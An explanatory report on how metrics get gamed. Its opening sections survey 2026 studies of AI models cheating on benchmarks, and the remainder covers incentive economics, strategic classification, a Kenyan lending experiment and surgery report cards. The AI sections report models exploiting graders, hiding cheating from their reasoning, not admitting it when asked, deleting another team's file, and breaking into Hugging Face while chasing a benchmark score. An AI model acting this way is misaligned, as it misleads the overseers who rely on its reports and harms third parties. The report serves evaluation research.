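Cheating rates measured in 2026 range from under 1% to over 75%, depending on the model and the test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted actions outside the rules of its cybersecurity tests, and every model it checked attempted some. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI tested five models, all from OpenAI or Anthropic, and that the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was 14.1%.

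*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study by the security company Dreadnode of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, found higher rates of cheating. Without any instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time but solved the task honestly only 26.1% of the time, so over a third of the passes involved cheating. An earlier audit by the US standards agency NIST had found cheating in 0.3% of logs from a similar benchmark. The two rates aren't directly comparable, since NIST's is a share of all logs and Dreadnode's is a share of passes. But an unaudited pass rate could be far too high.

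Other researchers plant opportunities to cheat and count how often a model takes them. *CheatBench* (2026), from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, does this in ten task categories, including mathematics, coding and office work. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives overall cheating rates of 11% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for both Gemini and DeepSeek, and 78% for Grok.

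The security firm Gray Swan published its own comparison in December 2026, based on repeated runs of 25 scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Claude Opus 5.5 appears in both comparisons, at 11% in one and 4.1% in the other, so the rate depends on the test as well as the model. Both comparisons also count behavior other than exploiting a grader. *CheatBench* includes sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Gray Swan's definition covers harmful ways of reaching a goal, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that made room in shared storage by deleting a file another team was still using. *CheatBench* warns that a low score shows only that an agent did not take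 the opportunities the researchers planted.

Some cheating probably goes uncounted. Researchers often look for it by having another language model read the agent's written reasoning afterwards, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) treats as a weakness of current methods. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning and did not reliably admit it when asked. Counts based on what models write about their own behaviour rely on self-reporting, as NHS waiting times did when hospitals reported their own.

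### Can developers reduce it?

Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. In the Dreadnode study, the strictest prompt listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. Kouremetis found that this prompt cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight of the 22 models still passed some tasks by cheating. Four models cheated more under a stricter prompt, though this could be chance because each model attempted only 23 tasks with each prompt.

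Training may achieve more, although the clearest claim that it does comes from OpenAI, which was testing its own models. After the break-in described below, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it is allowed to act on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI adds for customers, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

Gray Swan's later results give this some independent support. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, the firm pays for its public assessments itself, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places. The large differences between developers suggest that greater capability doesn't inevitably lead to cheating. But the models differ in many ways besides any training against cheating, so the comparison can't isolate that training's effect.

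A fall in detected cheating could also mean that models have become better at hiding it. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which OpenAI penalised a model for reasoning that revealed deception. The model eventually learned to hide the signs in its reasoning but kept deceiving. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because OpenAI's monitoring caught it. It also credits OpenAI with not training against the model's written reasoning. METR might become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour. To tell honest models from evasive ones, testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, which they normally lack before a model's release.

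### Intent

Gaming, in the sense used here, does not require an intention to deceive. Developers have to choose between candidate versions even without a leaderboard, and a leaderboard is one reasonable source of evidence. Meta's 27 private entries therefore show that it had a chance to benefit from selection, but not why it entered so many. Contamination is even weaker evidence of intent, because a developer can cause it without noticing.

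The evidence is mixed on whether models recognise their own cheating as wrong. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) argues that models understand what users want, since they show awareness that their behaviour departs from it and disavow cheating when asked. But when the five models in AISI's tests were asked afterwards about their cheating, they called it wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The two findings concern different models and tasks, and neither establishes what caused the behaviour. A model can condemn cheating when asked even if its knowledge that cheating is wrong played no part in what it did during the task.

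The effect of instructions gives a better clue. A model that searches the web for a solution but stops when told not to may not have treated the search as cheating. That could explain much of the drop from 33.0% to 8.5% in the Dreadnode study. It can't explain the cheating that continued under an explicit ban, though a model can fail to follow instructions without planning to deceive.

In the most serious known case, AI models also seem to have been pursuing a score. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026 while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Pursuing a score in this test doesn't establish that the models have lasting goals outside it.

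An evaluator can prepare for such behaviour without knowing what, if anything, a model wants. Kovařík and colleagues argue that it is enough for a system to behave as if it were reasoning strategically. They mention a simulated robot hand that researchers trained with human feedback to grasp an object. The hand learned only to look as if it were grasping it, because that was easier and the human judges approved.

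## How heavily should an evaluator rely on a metric that can be gamed?

An evaluator who expects gaming can keep using a metric but should usually rely on it less, by paying a smaller bonus for each point or giving it less weight in a decision. How much less depends on what the metric is for. A company that pays by the metric to get useful work is worse off when the bonus leads people to put effort into gaming. If a platform uses the metric to identify good sellers, its ranking becomes less accurate when some sellers game more than others.

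### Paying for work

Suppose an operator in the call centre can put effort into fixing faults or into persuading callers to ring back the next day. Let e = (e₁, e₂) be the amounts of effort she puts into each. Her disutility from effort is ½|e|² = ½(e₁² + e₂²), so each extra unit of either kind tires her more than the last. Her work is worth f·e = f₁e₁ + f₂e₂ to the company and raises the metric by g·e = g₁e₁ + g₂e₂. The company pays her a salary plus a bonus of b for each point on the metric.

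An extra unit of effort on a task earns the operator b times that task's effect on the metric. She adds effort until this equals the extra cost, which happens at e₁ = bg₁ and e₂ = bg₂. She therefore divides her effort in proportion to each task's effect on the metric, regardless of what the task is worth to the company. A higher bonus increases her effort on both tasks by the same proportion.

The total surplus is the value of the work minus the cost of the effort, or b(f·g) − ½b²|g|². The salary only divides this surplus between the company and the operator, so the company does best by maximizing it. The best rate is b = f·g/|g|², which yields a surplus of (f·g)²/(2|g|²).

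The setting with several tasks comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom. George Baker derived a rate of the same form in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992). In his model, the agent learns only after signing the contract how much her effort will move the metric and how much that effort will be worth.

Let a unit of effort on faults be worth 1 to the company and a unit spent on repeat calls be worth nothing, so f = (1, 0). Let the first add one point to the metric and the second add two, so g = (1, 2). The best rate is then 1/5:

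| Bonus per point | Effort on faults | Effort on repeat calls | Value to company | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 |

With a perfect metric, one that counted only fixed faults, the company would set a rate of 1 and the surplus would be 0.5. With the gameable metric, a rate of 1 produces a loss of 1.5, and any rate above 0.4 is worse than no bonus.

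Even at the best rate, the gameable metric yields only a fifth of the surplus that a perfect one would. Improving the metric can therefore be worth more than fine-tuning the bonus. If the company changed its software so that a unit of effort on repeat calls added one point instead of two, the best rate would rise to 0.5 and the surplus to 0.25.

The surplus at the best rate is ½|f|² cos²θ, where θ is the angle between f and g. Doubling the points for every call doubles g's length without changing its direction, so the company would halve the rate and end up with the same surplus. Data from before the bonus may not help the company estimate the angle, because operators had no reason to generate repeat calls then.

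Noise in the metric, like distortion, is a reason to set a lower rate. If the metric also contains random error with variance σ², and the operator has risk aversion r, the best rate in the standard version of this model falls to f·g/(|g|² + rσ²). With rσ² = 5, it would be 0.1 instead of 0.2. A longer measuring period could average out the random error but not the distortion, because operators would still generate repeat calls.

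### When a flat wage beats any bonus

In the model above, a small enough bonus always helps if f·g is positive, because a little wasted effort does very little harm. The company should forgo a bonus only when the metric moves with nothing the company values. Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for a flat wage also assumes that people will do some useful work without a bonus, and that attention they give to one task is unavailable for another.

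Suppose an operator willingly works eight hours a day for a flat wage and doesn't mind how she divides them between closing calls and writing notes for colleagues. The company needs both, so the value of her day is the hours on calls multiplied by the hours on notes. It asks for four hours of each and gets a value of 16. The company can count calls perfectly but can't judge notes. If it offers even a penny per call, she spends all eight hours on calls, and the value falls to zero. A larger bonus might get her to work ten hours, but she would spend them all on calls, so the value would still be zero.

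The example shows why measuring one task accurately isn't enough to justify paying a bonus for it, though few real operators would switch completely for a penny. The flat wage is better here because the neglected work is essential and she would have done it willingly without the bonus. The company has no such reason to withhold a bonus from an agent who does nothing without one. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing jobs so that one worker does the easily measured tasks and can earn bonuses for them, while another does the rest on a salary.

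### Judging agents who differ in their ability to game

An evaluator may use a metric to find out how good an agent is, without needing to motivate work. Researchers who study automated decisions call this problem strategic classification. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) uses the same quadratic cost of effort as the call-centre example. It distinguishes causal features, which change the true outcome when a person improves them, from non-causal features, which can change only the score. The cases below involve only non-causal features.

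Gaming makes a metric less informative when some agents inflate their scores more than others. A high seller rating, for example, could then mean a good product or a seller who is good at getting fake reviews. If every seller inflated its rating by the same amount, gaming would not harm the evaluator's judgment. A platform that knew every seller had added half a star could subtract it, and the ranking would be right, though the sellers would have wasted their effort.

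*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) describes each agent by two numbers, a *natural action* (what it would do if nobody were judging it) and a *gaming ability*. As the stakes rise, the observed action reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action. Showing the same data to more observers can therefore make it less informative for those who already use it. For example, if landlords began to check credit scores, borrowers would have more reason to manage their scores, and lenders might learn less from the scores.

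In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) ask how an evaluator should use such data. Let a seller's quality q and gaming ability γ be independent, each with an average of zero and a variance of 1. The platform estimates quality by multiplying the observed rating x by a weight w. A higher weight makes inflation more worthwhile, so a seller inflates by w times its gaming ability:

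x = q + wγ

The platform's estimate is wx, or wq + w²γ. Its error, the average squared difference between the estimate and true quality, is therefore (1 − w)² + w⁴. The first term comes from giving too little credit for real quality, and the second from giving credit for gaming.

A naive platform fits its rule to data from before it started ranking sellers. In that data, ratings equal quality, so the platform gives ratings a weight of 1. Sellers respond, and the error rises to 1, the same as if the platform ignored ratings and treated all sellers as average.

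A more careful platform collects new data and refits the rule. When sellers inflate according to a weight w, the best-fitting weight is 1/(1 + w²). Starting from 1, the platform moves to 0.5, then to 0.8 because the lower weight has made ratings more trustworthy, then to 0.61, and so on, with each change smaller than the last. It settles where the weight it uses is also the best-fitting weight, at w³ + w = 1, which gives a weight of about 0.68 and an error of 0.318.

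If the platform can commit to a weight before sellers act, it can do better by minimising (1 − w)² + w⁴ directly. The solution satisfies 2w³ + w = 1, which gives a weight of about 0.59 and an error of 0.289. Splitting the error into two parts shows where the gain comes from:

| Weight on the rating | Error from what the data no longer reveal | Error from not using the data fully or correctly | Total error |
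|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore it) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.59 (commit in advance) | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |
| 0.68 (fit after the fact) | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| 1 (naive) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

At 0.68, the platform makes the best use of the data it has, so lowering the weight slightly adds almost no error from using that data imperfectly. But a slightly lower weight also leads sellers to game less, which makes the data better. Lowering the weight from 0.68 to 0.65 adds 0.004 to the error from imperfect use and cuts the error from lost information by 0.021. The platform should keep lowering the weight until a further cut would add as much error as it removes, which happens at 0.59.

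Anticipating gaming removes over two-thirds of the naive platform's error here, and committing to a weight in advance removes only about 9% of what remains. Frankel and Kartik show that when quality and gaming ability are independent, the committed weight is at least about 79% of the weight an evaluator would settle on by refitting.

Correlation between quality and gaming ability can change the result a great deal. If the sellers of poor products game the most, inflation narrows the ratings gap between good and bad sellers, and the best weight can be above 1 to widen the gap again. In an extreme version of this case, refitting is hardly better for the evaluator than ignoring the data, while commitment gives almost perfect accuracy.

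An evaluator that wants something besides quality may also need a different rule. If it wants to spare agents the burden of gaming, as a government might when setting eligibility rules for a benefit, it should put even less weight on the data. But a college may value the ability to prepare for a test, which could help a student in later courses. With the numbers above, if gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the evaluator wants to measure, the evaluator should put more weight on the data than refitting would give.

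### The temptation to use the data fully

Once the platform has announced a weight of 0.59 and sellers have acted on it, the weight that best fits their ratings is 0.74. Switching to it would reduce the error from 0.289 to 0.258. The platform therefore has reason to break its promise, and its analysts would see the announced rule as a mistake because it ignores useful information. But if sellers expect the switch, they will inflate more from the start, and the platform will end up back at 0.68.

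Competition can also make the commitment impossible. A single large search engine affects how much website owners game, so it can benefit from promising to under-use their data. A small bank has little effect on how borrowers manage their credit histories, so if it under-uses those histories, it makes worse loans than its competitors and gains nothing. Frankel and Kartik therefore treat the refitted weight as a prediction for competitive markets, and they suggest that government policy, or even collusion, could make everyone's decisions more accurate. In their college admissions example, colleges would collectively learn more from test scores if they all relied on them less, but each would prefer to use them fully.

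One remedy is to keep the detailed data from the decision-maker. In *Scoring Strategic Agents*, Ball (2025) studies an intermediary who observes several features of an agent and combines them into a single score, as a credit bureau does for lenders. The decision-maker sees only the score and makes the best decision it can from it. The best score gives some features less weight than they deserve, which discourages distortion, and gives others more, so that the score is still right on average. The decision-maker prefers this to seeing all the features, because seeing them would tempt it to abandon the weights that discourage distortion.

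A second feature added to the seller example shows how this works. Suppose the platform also has reports from mystery shoppers, which sellers can't influence but which contain random error with a variance of 1. The results for different arrangements are:

| What the decision-maker can do | Weight on ratings | Weight on shoppers' reports | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees both and decides after the fact | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.205 |
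| Sees only the best score | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.193 |
| Commits to a rule in advance | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.188 |

The score captures over two-thirds of the benefit of full commitment. If the intermediary only cut the weight on ratings, the decision-maker would notice that scores were too cautious and scale them back up, which would restore the sellers' incentive to game the ratings. The higher weight on shoppers' reports prevents this by making the score accurate without rescaling.

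Frankel and Kartik suggest applying the same reasoning to real credit scores, giving more relative weight to the length of a borrower's credit history and less to the share of available credit they use, if the length is harder to manipulate. But adding features doesn't always solve the problem. Ball proves in an online appendix that if agents differ in their ability to distort every feature, and in every weighted combination of these abilities, no equilibrium of the model fully reveals quality.

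### Tests that allow for falsification

A test that ends in approval or rejection calls for a different adjustment. In *Test Design under Falsification* (2022), Eduardo Perez-Richet and Vasiliki Skreta study an agent who wants approval and can secretly falsify what the test measures, at a cost. The best test sets a stricter standard than the evaluator's true standard and relies on some falsification by agents who deserve approval. It may also give some agents below the true standard a chance of passing, so they have less reason to falsify.

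Suppose a regulator wants to approve devices with a true safety score of at least 50, and each point a manufacturer falsifies costs it a tenth of what approval is worth. If the pass mark is 50, manufacturers of devices with true scores between 40 and 50 will falsify their way to approval. If the regulator raises the pass mark to 60, the manufacturer of a device with a true score of 52 will pay for eight false points, but a device with a true score of 48 would need twelve, which would cost more than approval is worth. The regulator then approves the right devices, although those with true scores between 50 and 60 pass on falsified scores.

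This solution requires room at the top of the scale. If no device can score above 55, even the strictest possible pass mark lets through every device with a true score above 45. The regulator can improve on this by making approval partly random. The chance of approval would rise steadily from zero at a score of 45 to one half at 50, then stay at one half for scores below 55. Only a score of 55 would guarantee approval.

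A device with a true score of 48 now has a 30% chance of approval if its manufacturer reports honestly. Falsifying the score up to 55 would guarantee approval but cost 70% of what approval is worth, so the manufacturer gains nothing by it. The manufacturer of a device with a true score of 52 still prefers to falsify up to 55, because this leaves it with 70% of the value of approval instead of a 50% chance of approval. The regulator therefore approves every safe device. If true scores are evenly spread between 45 and 50, it wrongly approves a quarter of the devices in that range instead of all of them.

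Commitment matters here too, because a regulator who saw a score of 48 would want to refuse approval, and manufacturers who expected this would go back to falsifying. A testing laboratory that reports only "pass" or "fail" would remove this temptation. Ball's intermediary withholds the features for much the same reason. The regulator also has to accept that safe manufacturers spend money on falsification, which may be hard to defend in public.

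### A field experiment in Kenya

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) tested the idea of discounting manipulable data in an experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. They built an app that imitated those of digital lenders, which decide whom to lend to by analysing how applicants use their phones. About 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding digital loan at the time. Gaming was already a problem for these lenders. One fraudster had used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rules and then took $30,000 in a day.

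Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid participants according to what the app predicted about them. In some weeks, a participant could earn up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app guessed from her phone use that she had a high income. Other participants earned money for using their phones as, for example, an intelligent person would. The researchers knew the participants' actual characteristics from a survey at enrolment, so they could measure how far each prediction was from the truth.

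The researchers first needed to know how people used their phones without incentives and how easily people could change that use. In control weeks, payment didn't depend on phone use. In other weeks, each participant received a randomly chosen offer for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call. The researchers used the responses to estimate the cost of manipulating each behaviour, assuming, as in the models above, that this cost rises with the square of the change.

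Texts were much easier to manipulate than calls. In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) estimate a cost parameter of 0.035 US cents for texts sent, 0.48 for calls made and 1.11 for calls received. In their model, a typical participant paid one cent per action would therefore send about 29 more texts in a week but make only about two more calls.

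People also differed in their ability to game, and in Frankel and Kartik's model this difference is why manipulation harms the evaluator. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the study, found that a participant at the 90th percentile of gaming ability could manipulate phone use 2.5 times as easily as one at the 10th.

The researchers then compared two ways of choosing a rule. LASSO, a standard statistical method, assumes that behaviour will stay as it was in the training data. The "strategy-robust" method chooses the weights that will predict best after people have responded to them. For predicting income, the LASSO rule paid 0.625 cents for each call made and deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent, because high earners made more calls and sent fewer texts. The robust rule paid slightly less for each call, 0.542 cents, but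 deducted only 0.107 cents for each text. It also dropped incoming texts and added a small deduction for texts in the evening.

In the final phase, the app randomly assigned participants to one of the two rules and either kept the rule secret or disclosed it. Those who saw their rule got the formula in plain language and a calculator with sliders that showed what different behaviour would earn. Across all the characteristics that the app predicted, the 2020 version reports these typical errors, measured as root mean squared error:

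| Rule | Error when secret | Error when disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (LASSO) | $4.00 | $4.93 |
| Strategy-robust | $3.80 | $4.31 |

With disclosure, the robust rule's error was about 13% lower. In the 2025 version, disclosure reduced performance by an estimated 23% for the standard rule and 9.3% for the robust one. The robust method thus reduced this loss by 59%, with a standard error of 18.7 percentage points. A conventional 95% interval would run from about 22% to 96%, so the benefit is fairly clear, though its size is uncertain.

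Secrecy gave the standard rule some protection, since participants who were told only to act like high earners often seemed to change their behaviour in the wrong direction. But an evaluator may not be able to count on secrecy, because people may eventually work out the rule. The robust rule guards against a leak, and in this experiment it performed at least as well as the standard rule even while both were secret.

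The experiment is a better test of resistance to gaming than of useful prediction. Phone use explained only about 2% of the differences in income between participants, and the typical errors in the table were larger than the average payment of about $3. The comparison of disclosed rules rests on fewer than 500 weekly observations. Participants also had only a short time to discover new ways to game, whereas digital borrowers can keep learning for years.

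The results do cast doubt on the usual practice of retraining a rule whenever people learn to game it. Retraining converged in the seller example, but Björkegren and colleagues simulate a case with three behaviours where it never does. A standard rule has an error of 0.25 on its training data and 4,198 once people respond. Retraining lowers the error to 1,491, but the next round raises it to 4,215, and the swings are even wider after a thousand rounds. The robust rule's error is 6.86. The researchers chose the numbers to show how badly retraining can fail, so the example isn't evidence of how often this happens.

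### What the evaluator has to know

To choose the right discount, an evaluator needs to know how hard each feature is to game and how much that difficulty varies between agents. In Frankel and Kartik's model, when quality and gaming ability are independent, the best weight depends only on how much gaming varies between agents compared with how much quality does. The evaluator also needs to know how agents would behave without incentives, and the true value of what it is trying to measure for at least a sample of them. The researchers in the Kenyan study had all of this because they started before there was any rule to game, surveyed everyone and assigned incentives at random.

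Cheaper sources of information may be good enough for some purposes. The researchers asked 177 people, including academics, research assistants and online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to the incentives. The guesses implied costs that were too low, but their correlation with the measured costs was 0.75. Survey questions about hypothetical payments were less good at distinguishing between behaviours. The answers implied that manipulating calls was only about 1.4 times as costly as manipulating texts, compared with about 14 times in the experiment. Even so, Björkegren and colleagues calculate that a rule based on the survey costs would achieve about four-fifths of the robust method's advantage when predicting income, but none of it when predicting intelligence. The researchers never used the survey-based rules to pay anyone, so these figures are the model's predictions.

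Moderate errors in the costs may not matter much when the alternative is to ignore gaming altogether. In a simulation in the 2020 version, the standard rule had an error of 3,961. The robust rule had an error of 1.9 with the true costs, and 10.8 when the researchers doubled the costs and left out how behaviours affect one another.

An evaluator who doesn't know that a way of gaming exists has a harder problem. Suppose the company in the call-centre example has never thought of repeat calls. It believes its metric is perfect, so it sets the bonus at 1 and expects a surplus of 0.5, but the result is a loss of 1.5. The metric reaches 5 points instead of the expected 1, which is some warning, but a manager who trusts the metric may take this as proof that the bonus is a great success.

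The company could still find the best rate without discovering what its operators are doing, if it could occasionally measure solved problems directly. It could offer a small bonus to some operators and follow up a random sample of their callers. A bonus rate of b raises the value of the work by b(f·g) and the metric by b|g|². The gain in value divided by the gain in the metric is f·g/|g|², which is the best rate. In the example, a bonus of 0.1 would raise the metric by 0.5 and the value by 0.1, so each extra point is worth 0.2 and the company should pay 0.2 for it.

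A trial of this kind requires enough agents to compare and a trustworthy measure of the target outcome, at least for a sample. A call centre with two hundred operators may have both. A regulator that oversees a handful of AI developers has too few to randomise and may not know what to measure in a follow-up. The result also holds only while agents keep gaming in the same way. If the operators find an easier trick after the trial, the rate will be too high, and the company will have to measure again. Linear rules like this one have a separate justification when the evaluator can't list everything the agent might do, but that justification establishes only a guaranteed minimum, not the best rate.

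## Can a metric reward only the difference the agent makes?

Putting less weight on a metric reduces the incentive to game it but doesn't change what it measures. An evaluator can also try to measure something better. A hospital whose surgical patients nearly all survive may have excellent surgeons, or it may operate on people who would have survived anyway. To credit the hospital only with the difference it makes, the evaluator has to compare its patients' outcomes with what would have happened without the treatment (the counterfactual outcome).

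### Surgery report cards in New York and Pennsylvania

In December 1990, New York's health department began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, which routes blood around blocked arteries in the heart. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing both hospital and surgeon rates that November. Both states adjusted the rates for recorded differences in how ill the patients were.

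*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives several reasons why surgeons might still avoid very ill patients. A surgeon can see how severe a patient's diabetes is, while the analysts may know only that she has it. Weaker surgeons can also make themselves harder to distinguish from better ones by operating on healthy patients, whose results probably differ less from surgeon to surgeon. And because a death rate is often based on few operations, a couple of unlucky deaths can ruin a surgeon's reputation, even if the adjustment is right on average.

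Earlier evidence was mixed. In one survey, 63% of cardiac surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery. But studies of New York's records found that fewer patients were dying after the operation and concluded that care had improved. These studies looked only at people who had the surgery. If surgeons turn away the sickest patients, the death rate falls even if the operations themselves don't improve.

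Dranove and colleagues therefore studied elderly heart-attack patients, a group that surgeons could not choose. Most bypass operations are elective, but a heart attack is an emergency, so almost everyone who survives the first minutes goes to hospital. The data were records from Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, on about 1.77 million of these patients between 1987 and 1994. The researchers compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states, and measured how ill patients were by their hospital use in the year before admission.

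After the report cards appeared, prior hospital use among bypass patients fell by about 4–5% relative to other states, with no such fall among heart-attack patients as a whole. A heart-attack patient's chance of having a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from an average of about 13%. All of this increase was among healthier patients, those who had not been in hospital the year before. Sicker patients became less likely to have angioplasty, an alternative to bypass that widens the artery from inside.

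The healthier patients gained little from the extra surgery. The sicker ones had more repeat heart attacks, and their readmissions for heart failure rose by about two percentage points, a large increase given that the average for all heart-attack patients was 9.4% in 1994. The evidence on deaths is weaker. Deaths among sicker patients rose by 0.8 percentage points in one version of the analysis but did not change significantly in another.

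When Dranove and colleagues applied the earlier studies' method to their own data, counting only people who had bypass surgery, deaths within a year appeared to fall by about one percentage point. The published metric was improving while the sicker heart patients were doing worse.

The report cards also seem to have helped patients find stronger hospitals, since teaching hospitals treated more of the severely ill. Patients became less likely to have any of the main procedures within a day of admission. Refusing patients and moving them to a better hospital both take time, so some of the harm may have come from transfers rather than refusals.

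*Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality report cards* (2012), a post on the Healthcare Economist blog, raises the related objection that patients and surgeons choose each other at the same time, which makes it difficult for a study of public report cards to separate the two choices. Patients' choices could easily explain a change in which hospital they went to, but they less naturally explain why the extra operations all went to healthier people. The post also cites later work by Chen and Meinecke that likewise found both selection and better quality when report cards were public.

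Another limit of the study is that only two states adopted these report cards, so some other change in their cardiac care could have affected the results. The harm to sicker patients remained when the researchers used only three nearby states for comparison, and when they allowed New York and Pennsylvania to have their own trend, but the increase they had found in hospital spending was no longer statistically significant. The data cover at most the first four years, too short a time to see whether poor surgeons would eventually leave the field or improve.

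Dranove and colleagues suggest reporting on everyone who has an illness instead of everyone who has an operation. A hospital judged on all its heart-attack patients can't improve its figures by denying one of them an operation that would help. But this requires the evaluator to know what happened to the patients the hospital didn't treat.

### Three ways to reward a hospital

*Operationalizing Counterfactual Metrics* (Wang, Bates and colleagues, 2023) studies a regulator who sees outcomes only for treated patients. The regulator announces a reward, and the hospital chooses whom to treat to maximize its expected reward. In the model, treatment costs the hospital nothing, though the hospital's capacity may be limited.

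For a patient with characteristics x, let μ₀(x) be the expected outcome without treatment and μ₁(x) the expected outcome with it. The effect of treatment is τ(x) = μ₁(x) − μ₀(x). The regulator wants the sum of these effects over all treated patients to be as large as possible. Regret is the gap between the best sum the hospital could have achieved and the one it did achieve. (The paper states both per patient.)

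The regulator can choose between three rewards, where Y is a treated patient's actual outcome and μ̂₀(x) is the regulator's estimate of the outcome without treatment:

- the *average treated outcome*, which is the average of Y over treated patients;
- the *average effect on the treated*, which is the average of Y − μ̂₀(x) over treated patients;
- the *total treatment effect*, which is the sum of Y − μ̂₀(x) over treated patients.

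Suppose a hospital has 300 patients in three equal groups. In the healthiest group, 99% survive without surgery and 98% with it. In the middle group, surgery raises survival from 95% to 97%, and in the sickest group from 40% to 70%. If the regulator's estimates are right, the rewards lead to these results:

| Reward | Group the hospital operates on | Hospital's score | Lives saved | Regret, in lives |
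|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average treated outcome | healthiest | 98% | −1 | 33 |
| Average effect on the treated | sickest | 30 points | 30 | 2 |
| Total treatment effect | middle and sickest | 32 lives | 32 | 0 |

Under the first reward, a hospital that saved 32 lives by operating on the middle and sickest groups would report a survival rate of only 83.5%. It would score better by operating on healthy people who don't need surgery, even though this loses one life. Wang and colleagues show that the regret is unbounded if untreated outcomes are unbounded, because the reward stays the same however badly patients would do without treatment. The loss in this example is limited only because survival rates can't fall below zero.

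The second reward gives the hospital no reason to operate on people whom surgery harms, so the regret can't exceed the total benefit of the best policy, which is 32 lives here. But the hospital still turns away the middle group, because operating on them would lower the average effect from 30 points to 16.

This loss can be close to the maximum. Wang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the records of 300 horses with colic and used it to simulate how each would fare with and without surgery. A simulated hospital rewarded for the average effect on the treated operated on only 0.4% of the horses and achieved about 5% of the possible benefit. A real hospital that earns money from each operation wouldn't go so far, but it would still have reason to avoid patients who would lower its average.

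If the hospital is rewarded for its total treatment effect, its expected reward equals the number of lives it saves, so its interests match the regulator's. This remains true if capacity is limited. For example, a hospital with time for only 100 operations would choose the sickest group.

Ordinary risk adjustment doesn't achieve this if it compares patients with similar patients who also had surgery. A hospital with average surgeons would then score zero on all three groups. It would have no reason to avoid the sickest patients, but also no reason to prefer those who benefit or to spare the healthiest an operation that harms them. Counting survivors instead of averaging them isn't enough either. The hospital would then operate on all 300 patients and save 31 lives, which is a good result only because surgery harms so few people in this example.

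The regulator therefore needs an estimate of untreated outcomes, and errors in it matter most where treatment helps only slightly. If the regulator thinks 98% of the middle group would survive without surgery, when the true figure is 95%, operating on that group lowers the hospital's score. The hospital refuses to operate, and two people die who could have lived. A three-point error for the sickest group would not change the hospital's decision, since surgery raises their survival rate by 30 points.

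### When the hospital knows more about its patients

Suppose the hospital can tell the three groups apart, but the regulator knows only that 78% of all these patients would survive without surgery. This average is exactly right, but it is misleading when applied to each group. The hospital gains 20 points for each healthy patient it operates on (98 − 78) and 19 for each patient in the middle group, but loses 8 for each of the sickest. It therefore refuses the sickest patients and saves one life instead of 32.

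Wang and colleagues prove that this kind of loss, the regret, is at most 2γ per patient, where γ is the average size of the gap between the regulator's estimate of a patient's untreated outcome and the better estimate the hospital could make. In the example the gaps are 21, 17 and 38 points, so γ is about 25 points. The limit is therefore about 152 lives among 300 patients, compared with an actual regret of 31 lives.

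The bound is very loose in this case, though Wang and colleagues construct other cases where the regret comes arbitrarily close to γ. The bound is most useful when the hospital's extra knowledge makes little difference. If γ were one percentage point, for instance, the regret could not exceed two lives per 100 patients. But a regulator would need the hospital's information to calculate γ, and it can't ask for information about a characteristic it has never thought of.

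A regulator does not always do better by taking more characteristics into account. Suppose the hospital also has 300 older patients, of whom 30% survive without surgery and 20% with it. A regulator that ignores age uses an average of 54% for everyone. The hospital then operates on all the younger patients, including the sickest, because 70% is above 54%. It does not operate on the older patients, and it saves 31 lives.

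If the regulator adjusts for age, its baseline is 78% for younger patients and 30% for older ones. The hospital goes back to refusing the sickest younger patients and saves only one life. The regulator's estimates are more accurate on average, with γ falling from about 29 points to 13, but 78% is much too high for the sickest younger patients. Before the adjustment, the older patients' poor prospects had lowered the baseline enough for the hospital to accept these younger patients.

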